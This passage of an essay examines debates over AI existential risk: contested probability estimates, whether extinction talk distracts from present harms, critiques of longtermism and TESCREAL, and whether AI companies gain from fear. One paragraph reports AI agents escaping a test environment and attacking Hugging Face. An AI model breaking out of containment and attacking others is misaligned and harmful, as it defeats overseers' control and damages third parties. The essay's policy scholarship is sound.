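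Price would reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that rough probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Too few shuttles had flown for statistics to settle the matter, but managers still had to decide whether to launch on a freezing morning. They overruled the engineers who warned that the cold could damage the rockets' seals, and seven people died. A government that refuses to estimate the risk from AI is likewise still deciding how much precaution to take.

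Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible advice when experts differ by a factor of eight, as they did in the tournament. But they also claim that strict limits on AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim also needs a judgement about probabilities, and if the estimates are too poor to justify a pause, they can't support this claim either.

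### Which policies the objections affect

The table separates the objections that concern only the far future from those that apply to any attempt to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

| Objection | Strong longtermism | Other policies against rare catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Fanaticism | A serious problem if the case depends on a tiny chance of an enormous future | Little problem if a policy has a realistic chance of saving people alive today |
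| High risk in every century | A serious problem unless the risk soon becomes very low | No problem, because people alive today benefit however long humanity lasts |
| Cluelessness | A serious problem, because far-future effects are the main justification | A smaller problem for officials who think foreseeable effects matter in their own right |
| Unreliable probabilities | A serious problem | A serious problem for new dangers such as AI, but less so for floods or asteroids |

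The unreliability of the estimates is therefore the only serious difficulty for an official who wants to protect her own citizens from AI and has no view about the far future. She also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that unprecedented international concern about AI needs an equally strong argument, and he does not believe anyone has given one. Price thinks the burden falls on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it would do much more harm than wrongly worrying about it. His rule is persuasive for precautions with few drawbacks, such as making companies report dangerous test results, but less so for a long pause, which would have far greater drawbacks and might itself raise the risk.

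## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Taking an unlikely catastrophe seriously has a cost if it uses up attention that people need for problems they already have. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Critics often state it as a single claim, but attention could shift in at least five places:

- *Public concern*: people who hear about extinction worry less about, say, biased hiring software.
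- *Media coverage*: editors run stories about rogue AI instead of stories about people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan.
- *Research money*: donors and governments pay for work on controlling future systems when they would otherwise have paid for work on fairness or privacy.
- *Legislators' time*: politicians hold hearings and write bills about catastrophes, and leave discrimination and surveillance for later.
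- *Company conduct*: companies earn a reputation for responsibility by warning about the future, and do less about the harm their products cause now.

Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. For example, voters might remain as worried about discrimination as before while their senators spend a year holding hearings on bioweapons.

### The critics' case

The dispute became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Three days later, DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the paper's co-author Timnit Gebru, published a reply from her and her co-authors. It called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harms of today's systems. It accused companies of exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, and warned about synthetic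 media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It called for laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and for gig workers, artists, migrants and the people who filter disturbing outputs to have a say. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that being able to ignore harms happening now is a privilege some people don't have.

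The reply's claim that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms goes too far, since the letter also dealt with propaganda, legal liability and watermarks. The reply agreed with the letter about watermarks. But the letter made these points secondary to its demand for a pause, which got most of the attention.

In June 2023 the journal Nature sided with the critics in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the debate, while other communities were left out. The editorial asked the organisers of the coming British summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities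 most at risk. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quoted that request and complained that the editorial had dismissed the danger from advanced AI without engaging with the arguments for it.

Many campaigners thought the organisers of the Bletchley summit had ignored such requests. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations from Britain, Europe and the United States. They called the summit a closed-door event for speculating about remote risks from AI systems, and objected that the makers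 of those systems were helping to write the rules. Their examples of present harms included an algorithm that fires a worker and a lender that penalises someone for their postcode. They did not dismiss future risks, and argued that dealing with today's problems would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, mentions distraction only in passing and leaves it for "another day". It mainly objects that longtermists focus on one catastrophe and so overlook others, such as climate change or a new pandemic, and how AI might help against them. It also holds that alarm about superintelligence did not sway the EU's regulators, a view that counts against the distraction hypothesis in Europe.

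The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has developed the most detailed version of the argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention and that work on present risks and work on future risks could in theory help each other. They think longtermist arithmetic prevents this, because even a small chance of extinction will always outweigh a human rights violation, however serious. They add that the arithmetic favours dangers with short, simple causes. In their example, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave humanity unable to deal with an existential threat, but longtermists give this chain of events much less attention than a rogue AI.

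This is a fair description of what strong longtermism implies if applied without limits, but a less accurate one of the people who influence AI policy. Effective altruists are divided over strong longtermism, and the officials behind the main policies of 2022 and 2023 justified them on grounds of national security and public safety. The point about long causal chains also applies less to longtermists who worry about value lock-in, because they already study how democracies might fail. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that the supposed bias needs empirical research.

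### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) turned the critics' case into a formal argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* so they could check each step. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter, so the paper does not come from neutral observers. But its version of the argument is close to the one in the *Nature* editorial.

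The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today. The table gives Swoboda and colleagues' answer on each effect.

| Supposed effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money could support work on both kinds of risk |
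| Technology executives dominate the debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. Academics and civil society groups take part too | Probably not. Executives already had power, and other industries usually play risks down | It could, but companies push for self-regulation in most markets |
| Companies steer the debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other methods, such as agreements that allegedly kept OpenAI's staff from alerting regulators | It could, if companies also played down present harms |
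| Politicians concentrate on future AI in their bills | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes, and Biden's order covered bias and fraud | The governor of California vetoed the bill about catastrophes | In principle, though leaders have not done this so far |

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention is not always a fixed quantity. Someone who studies how AI could cause a catastrophe may also have to study disinformation and cyberattacks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. A developer worried about bias might spend months cleaning the training data, work that a colleague worried about loss of control could consider useless.

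The paper concludes that the critics' claims are largely unsupported. That is reasonable given the evidence up to 2024, but the claims may still be true, and most of the counter-evidence consists of single examples. The four effects also leave out public concern and research money, so the paper hardly covers two of the five forms.

### Price's reply to Nature

If talk of extinction did take some attention away from present harms, whether that was a mistake would depend on how serious the risk of extinction is. Huw Price addressed this in his reply to *Nature*, which he first wrote with the historian Matthew Connelly as *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023). He published his own version the following year.

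Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Governments will have to regulate both, and choices they make about today's systems may limit what they can do about later ones. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for Time, the doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan likewise argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The signatories of the Bletchley letter had made much the same argument from the other side of the debate.

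Price also objects to the tone of the editorial, which compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand and called them fearmongering. He thinks the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss scientists like Stuart Russell so confidently, and calls their attitude "little short of reckless". He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors treat suspected heart attacks in many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts would rather risk acquitting a guilty person, because convicting an innocent one is the worse mistake.

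The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the risk, but it also shows why critics worry about distraction. An emergency room has a limited number of doctors, so a patient with a broken leg waits longer when the doctors are busy with false alarms. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and recommends coordination so that specialists do not duplicate work or ignore each other. He does not say how much attention each kind of risk should get. He also does not answer Nature's second complaint, because a government could take extinction seriously and still invite trade unions to its summit.

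Some critics think the risk is so small that any attention to it is wasted. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed an intelligence explosion, nobody had seen AI systems improve themselves recursively or scheme against their makers. Job losses, bias and concentrated computing power were already visible, so the paper recommends lowering our estimate of the danger. The absence of warning signs is evidence against the danger if we should have seen them by now. But the paper appeared in December 2025, and seven months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which weakens its claim that such signs were missing. The attack was nowhere near an extinction, but it harmed a company, so it was a present harm as well as a warning about future ones.

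### Public concern

The best test of any form of the hypothesis comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- *Study 1* (February 2024): 3,000 Americans.
- *Study 2* (May 2024): 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
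- *Study 3* (June 2024): 4,800 Americans.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a convenient test after seeing the results. In each study, they assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

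Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who read about extinction should have given present harms lower ratings. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

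| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
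| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not generally make them less worried about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, although only one is significant, so a frightening headline may even make people slightly more nervous about AI in general. In every group of Study 3, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms were more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact if they happened.

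One result fits the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not replicate this. Its reported P value implies that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so any distraction effect was probably small. Study 3's participants were also all American and rated every statement about present harms, whereas Study 2's were half British and each rated one statement chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than their paper's title.

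Ratings are also an imperfect measure of attention. Someone can give discrimination the same rating as before but write to her senator only about extinction. Asking people to rank the risks would test for a shift in attention more directly, because they can't move one risk up without moving another down. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings in their first two studies, but their published test of the hypothesis uses the three ratings.

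Other surveys also suggest that people can worry about both. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. The researchers recommended that governments balance their efforts across all the risks. Several of them work at Rethink Priorities, which has close links to effective altruism. They emailed 8,000 experts to recruit the 120, so the expert figures may not represent the profession.

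All of these surveys are more than two years old, and the public has heard much more about extinction since. But in the October 2026 poll for ABC News, taken after a summer of attacks by AI agents and warnings from AI company employees, about twice as many Americans saw a high risk of job losses as saw a high risk of extinction. The evidence is mostly against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about the public's worries.

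A survey experiment can't show what institutions do. Participants read a handful of headlines once and answered questions shortly afterwards. None had to decide which story to print, which researcher to fund or which bill to put on a committee's agenda.

### Media coverage

Some ethicists hold journalists partly responsible for the distraction. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of them criticised technology leaders for predicting disasters and reporters for inviting those predictions. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines in which alarming coverage of AI often had existential themes.

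That study shows what alarming stories were about, but it doesn't show that they replaced others. Testing that would require counting stories about present harms before and after the open letters of 2023. Suppose a newspaper ran 50 such stories a year both before and after the letters, and afterwards also ran 100 a year about extinction. Critics could point out that present harms had fallen from all of its AI coverage to a third, while defenders could reply that it was running as many stories about them as before.

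Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had risen or stayed level as interest in existential risk grew. This is only indirect evidence about media coverage, because searches measure readers' interest. The dispute also gave the critics publicity. Reuters reported the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' objections because a letter about powerful AI had cited their paper, and Price notes that The Washington Post published an article sceptical of the "AI apocalypse" a week after Nature's editorial. The hypothesis is plausible but unproven as a claim about the media.

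### Research money and researchers

Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has given $336 million to AI safety research, that OpenAI has offered grants since 2023 for work on controlling superhuman systems, and that several governments now support the UK's Alignment Project. They believe this funding shows that resources are moving away from harms AI already causes.

The sums show that AI safety has rich supporters, but AI ethics lost money to it only if those supporters would otherwise have funded AI ethics. Open Philanthropy's other main causes were global health and animal welfare, so if its donors had never heard of existential risk, they would more likely have paid for bednets than for audits of hiring software. Grunewald also reported that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funds in 2023.

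Competition for public money is a more serious worry, because a government that pays for alignment research has less left for studying how its own welfare algorithms treat claimants. But it is unclear whether ministers would otherwise have funded the welfare research. When British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute in 2025 and ruled out work on bias, they gave security as the reason.

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms is more plausible when both compete for the same budget. Loi and colleagues suggest that research on how chatbots manipulate their users' emotions suffers when existential risk takes a large share of alignment funding. The same funders and laboratories could work on either subject, so a grant for one might replace a grant for the other. But many people in AI safety also consider manipulation part of their field, and the EU's code of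 practice lists it alongside loss of control.

Researchers' time is scarce too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out those about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers:

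| Type of paper | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only safety keywords | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Only ethics keywords | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Both | 609 | 9.5% |

Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They also measured how closely researchers were linked through chains of co-authors. Among pairs with one person from each field, 17% were connected within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if field labels were assigned at random. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields.

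These figures show that the two fields are separate, but not that one takes away from the other. They published almost exactly the same number of papers over the six years, which makes a large loss of researchers from ethics to safety unlikely, although the totals could hide a change in the most recent years. The fields are also less divided than the 83% suggests, since just over half of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

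Roytburg and Miller mention another reason why engineers may avoid AI ethics. A demand for justice or inclusion is hard to turn into instructions for building a model, while a test of whether a model resists misuse is easier to write. If this is right, some researchers might choose safety even without talk of extinction. Safety and ethics together made up only about 6% of the papers at these conferences, so both fields probably lose far more talent to work on making AI more capable than to each other.

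### Legislators' time

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 200 guidelines on AI from governments, companies, universities and other organisations in 37 countries. It classified 47% as concerned mainly with short-term problems, 52% with both short-term and long-term ones, and only 2% with long-term problems alone. The category covering both included documents about autonomous weapons, job losses and the environment, so a guideline could fall into it without discussing extinction. In an earlier review of 21 guidelines, Thilo Hagendorff criticised them for paying too little attention to long-term risks.

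Almost two-thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, before ChatGPT and the open letters, and 98% were guidelines without legal force. They show that official and corporate guidance started with present harms, but they cannot show whether lawmakers' priorities changed after 2023.

The measures adopted since then have not neglected present harms. Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, and California has separate laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots. Swoboda and colleagues treat Newsom's veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians were not preoccupied with catastrophe. But even a failed bill takes up hearings, staff and lobbyists, and SB 1047 occupied California's legislature from February until the end of its session. To tell whether it drew attention from present harms, we would need to know which bills legislators dropped or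 delayed to make room for it.

The two-day Bletchley summit is the clearest example of a trade-off, because its seats and hours were limited. Swoboda and colleagues defend the agenda by comparing it to that of a climate summit, where nobody expects delegates to spend equal time on habitat loss. The comparison is a fair answer to complaints about the subject but a poor one to the trade unions, who mainly objected that workers had no proper representation. Although the final declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, the people who deal with those problems every day had little part in the discussion.

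The hypothesis therefore holds for some meetings and agendas, but the laws themselves give it little support.

### Company conduct

Critics say talk of extinction is useful to AI companies. Nature argued that it attracts investors and weakens the case for regulation. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Thorstad wrote on his blog in 2024 that it also lets companies look concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure to deal with nearer harms. Loi and colleagues argue that if superintelligence never arrives, or people can control it, warning about it costs a company nothing, and if the worst happens, nobody will care about profits. By contrast, a rule against using copyrighted books as training data would cost companies money immediately.

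AI companies have an incentive to use fear of extinction to avoid regulation, but they have not behaved as though it helps them do so. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, the most serious American bill on catastrophic risk. Some executives have themselves argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, criticised the Bletchley summit's focus on existential risk. Meta later led the lobbying against strict rules for advanced models. A company can find it convenient to talk about present harms if it wants no rules for its most powerful systems, or about the distant future if it wants no rules for its current products.

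Swoboda and colleagues also observe that companies react to present harms when their reputation is at stake. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from making images of people after users found that it produced biased and historically inaccurate ones. Millions of people could see those images, but someone whom hiring software rejects unfairly may never find out, and so may never embarrass the company that made it. There is little evidence that warnings about extinction make companies neglect present harms, but companies already have an incentive to neglect harms that the public doesn't see.

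## Who gets to speak for future people?

Longtermism would face a political objection even if talk of extinction took no attention from present harms and every calculation behind it were sound. Somebody has to decide which risks the world should run on behalf of people who do not exist yet, and those people can't vote, complain or dismiss a spokesman who gets their wishes wrong. Parents and trustees also speak for others, but a child eventually grows up and a court can remove a trustee. Nobody can withdraw authority in this way from someone who persuades governments that they speak for the future. If everyone in Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives had a vote, the eight billion people alive today would hold fewer than one vote in a million.

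### Whose idea of a good future?

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made this objection from inside the field of existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021). They wanted more research on extinction but thought that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated it. They described this approach as a combination of strong longtermism, the utilitarian aim of the greatest total well-being, and *transhumanism*, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, for example by living for centuries or as software.

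Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men.

The combination affects what counts as a disaster. Bostrom's list of existential risks includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. By that definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without much new technology, just as it would if a nuclear war killed everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp suspect most people would find this strange.

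Ord's definition is more open, since it refers only to humanity's long-term potential. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential before deciding what it consists of. For example, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat, while someone else may be worried by faster progress. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are in Ord's promise that we will have time to think.

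This is a strong criticism of anyone who wants governments to prevent stagnation or the lock-in of bad values. It is weaker against policies to prevent extinction because, as Cremer and Kemp accept, most people would want to avoid extinction. The laws on frontier models don't depend on a shared idea of utopia either, since people who aren't transhumanists can also want to prevent the disasters that California's SB 53 covers.

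Cremer and Kemp also fear what governments might do in the name of survival. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which leaders take emergency powers in response to a threat and then keep them. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act still underpins much American surveillance. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

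Their main example from the field is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considers technologies that would destroy civilisation by default. Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send police or drones to stop a suspect. He was discussing a hypothetical world, but his summary for policymakers said that worldwide surveillance might have to be in place before such a technology appeared. By contrast, the AI measures that governments have adopted mostly monitor companies, by requiring tests and reports. The warning still matters, because an official who sincerely believed that everyone might die would find it hard to say which powers went too far.

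### Money and dissent

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer reports that senior scholars tried to stop the publication of her paper with Kemp, largely because they feared offending their funders. She writes that she and Kemp lost friends and collaborators over the paper, and that other effective altruists thanked them privately but didn't want their names connected with it.

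MacAskill replied under the post that he was sorry and offered to find money for more criticism of longtermism. Other grant-makers said the paper would not count against anyone, and one wrote that whoever had predicted a bad reaction did not speak for Open Philanthropy. A less sympathetic commenter thought the paper relied more on assertion than argument, and that this explained much of the hostility.

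Cremer does not name the scholars, so nobody can check her account. The grant-makers' replies are reassuring about their intentions, but a young researcher who needs a grant from the field's largest donor has a reason to keep quiet even if that donor is tolerant. By Cremer and Kemp's count, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI by December 2021. In a 2024 version of their paper, they add that the techno-utopian approach suits elites who contribute to existential risk.

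Other critics focus on what such donors gain. In 2022 Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs called longtermism an "ethical Trojan horse", arguing that its appealing concern for later generations could disguise the agenda of a privileged few. The New Republic argues that longtermism gives the very rich moral permission to pursue wealth as a step towards a better future, though it acknowledges that this is not true of everyone in the movement. It mentions a plan to buy the Pacific island of Nauru and build a bunker there where effective altruists could survive an apocalypse. The magazine attributes the idea to Bankman-Fried, but the memo that FTX's lawyers described in court was between his brother and an officer of FTX's charitable foundation. Nobody carried out the plan, but it is a clear example of a few people choosing who should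 survive.

Kessler (2024) argues in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* that if the future contains nearly all the value there will ever be, a living person matters mostly for her effect on it. Kessler quotes Beckstead's suggestion that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because workers in rich countries produce and invent more. Past injustices also lose their importance on this view. A claim for compensation for slavery is based on a past wrong, but a longtermist asks only which use of the money would most improve the future.

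Beckstead's passage is a fair example of the conclusions the arithmetic can produce, but the movement's donors have not acted on them. GiveWell's top charities save lives in some of the world's poorest countries because lives there cost less to save. Kessler also stretches the evidence in places. Bostrom once wrote that the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and Kessler applies this to the Holocaust and the Atlantic slave trade. Bostrom's own examples were the world wars, epidemics and industrial accidents, although his reasoning would also cover slavery.

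Kessler's evidence of influence includes remarks by billionaires. Elon Musk called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match" for his philosophy. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan wrote in 2015 that more people will live in future generations than live today. Neither remark is much of a guide to policy, since Zuckerberg's company later lobbied against strict rules.

### The countries outside the room

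Most research on existential risk comes from Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, while the risk, if real, falls on everyone. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that even the idea of a worst case depends on culture. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a property of a single powerful mind may fear a rogue superintelligence most. In the African tradition of Ubuntu, which emphasises relationships between people, intelligence has a different meaning, so the worst case may differ too.

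Gwagwa and Mollema write about AI rules in general rather than longtermism directly. The United States, the European Union and China are writing these rules, and other countries may have to accept them. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Gwagwa and Mollema describe two injustices. *Cultural imposition* happens when rules and systems made for one society spread to another that had no part in choosing them. *Hermeneutical injustice* happens when a group's experience is disregarded because the powerful have no concepts for it. A Kenyan regulator might, for instance, want to discuss how chatbots change relations between men and women, and find that the international agenda covers only bioweapons and bias in English. Gwagwa and Mollema want the United Nations to host negotiations in which smaller countries can bargain together.

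This argument applies to AI companies at least as strongly as to the people who want to restrain them. Nobody in Lagos voted for a company in California to build systems that its own chief executive thinks might kill everyone. If people have a right to a say in the risks that others impose on them, they have a reason to support regulating those companies, provided that they also help write the rules. Effective altruists are a small elite, but their views on this subject are not far from the public's. Polls in 2026 found that most American voters wanted companies to pause until Congress passed rules.

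### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and claim that longtermism belongs to a family of ideas with an ugly past. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for seven of these ideas:

- transhumanism;
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space;
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman AI fairly soon;
- rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky;
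- effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* explains that they wanted to know why so many companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They argue that much of the motivation goes back to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the history in two waves. First-wave eugenicists tried to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and governments in several countries sterilised people by force. Second-wave eugenicists put their hopes in genetic engineering and similar technology, which individuals could choose for themselves or their children. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave. They think that the old prejudices about race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI, and that companies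 use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do.

The historical link to eugenics has a real basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom briefly considered "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent in the 1990s.

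The argument is weakest where it infers what people believe now from who held an idea in the past. Marie Stopes, who opened Britain's first birth control clinic, was a eugenicist, but taking the pill today does not make a woman one. Similarly, someone can want companies to report dangerous incidents without having any view on human enhancement. Gebru and Torres have a partial answer. According to Globaia, which has published a simplified guide to their paper, their claim concerns the ideologies behind the race to AGI, and many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to those ideologies. This position is more careful but harder to test, since a researcher who denies holding the ideology may hold it without realizing.

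In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Brennan writes from within the rationalist community, and the article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism. Brennan does concede that Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will decide much of the future and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars, and that an outsider may not notice how unusual those assumptions are.

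Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks slowing it down would cause deaths. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) notes that Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while. A label that fits the leading opponents on both sides can help us identify what they take for granted, but a legislator can't use it to predict who will support her bill.

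Brennan also points out that every social movement does the things Torres complains about, such as raising funds, advising governments and courting influential people. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about power, because few movements this small have had so much money.

Some of the thesis's critics are themselves on the left. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) featured James Hughes, who directs a transhumanist think tank, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. In an earlier essay, they compared the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and argued that socialists need their own hopeful ideas about technology. Hughes has an obvious interest in defending transhumanism, but his politics show that a transhumanist need not want Silicon Valley's billionaires to run the future.

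### Do the companies gain from fear?

*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Deborah Raji raised this concern in Politico's investigation of congressional fellows, arguing that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. If a licence cost $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half.

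The argument is weaker when a law exempts small developers. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Start-ups would have been exempt until they trained a model that expensive, and a $5 million expense would then have been less than 5% of the training cost.

If the leading companies were using fear of extinction to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have supported strict rules when legislators proposed them. The table shows how some of them responded.

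| Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for advanced AI, 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | IBM and Meta lobbied against strict rules. Jack Clark of Anthropic said licences would look like picking winners |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk, who owned xAI. Anthropic said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Google, Meta, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz |
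| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Technology industry groups |
| Chip controls on China | Anthropic | Nvidia |
| Stricter or lighter rules, 2026 midterms | Anthropic paid for candidates who wanted stricter ones | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president paid for candidates who wanted lighter ones |

Altman's support for licences is the best evidence for Raji's charge. But in June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied European officials to loosen the AI Act, arguing that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. Companies can capture regulation by weakening it as well as by making it too expensive for rivals, and most of this record looks like an attempt to weaken it.

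Anthropic is the exception, and its position is harder to judge. It has supported rules that bind its competitors, including chip controls, which hold back its Chinese rivals, and SB 53, which mostly required what Anthropic already did. This support fits both self-interest and a sincere belief that AI is dangerous, and nothing in the company's lobbying distinguishes between these motives. A better test would be whether it supported a rule that was harder on Anthropic than on OpenAI or Google.

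Critics also charge that warnings of extinction serve to advertise AI. Kessler quotes Altman calling machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, when OpenAI did not yet exist and he had no AI model to sell. This suggests that advertising is not the whole explanation, though a sincere fear can later become a useful sales message. Kessler notes that Anthropic presents itself as the company that cares most about safety, which may attract cautious customers and idealistic engineers.

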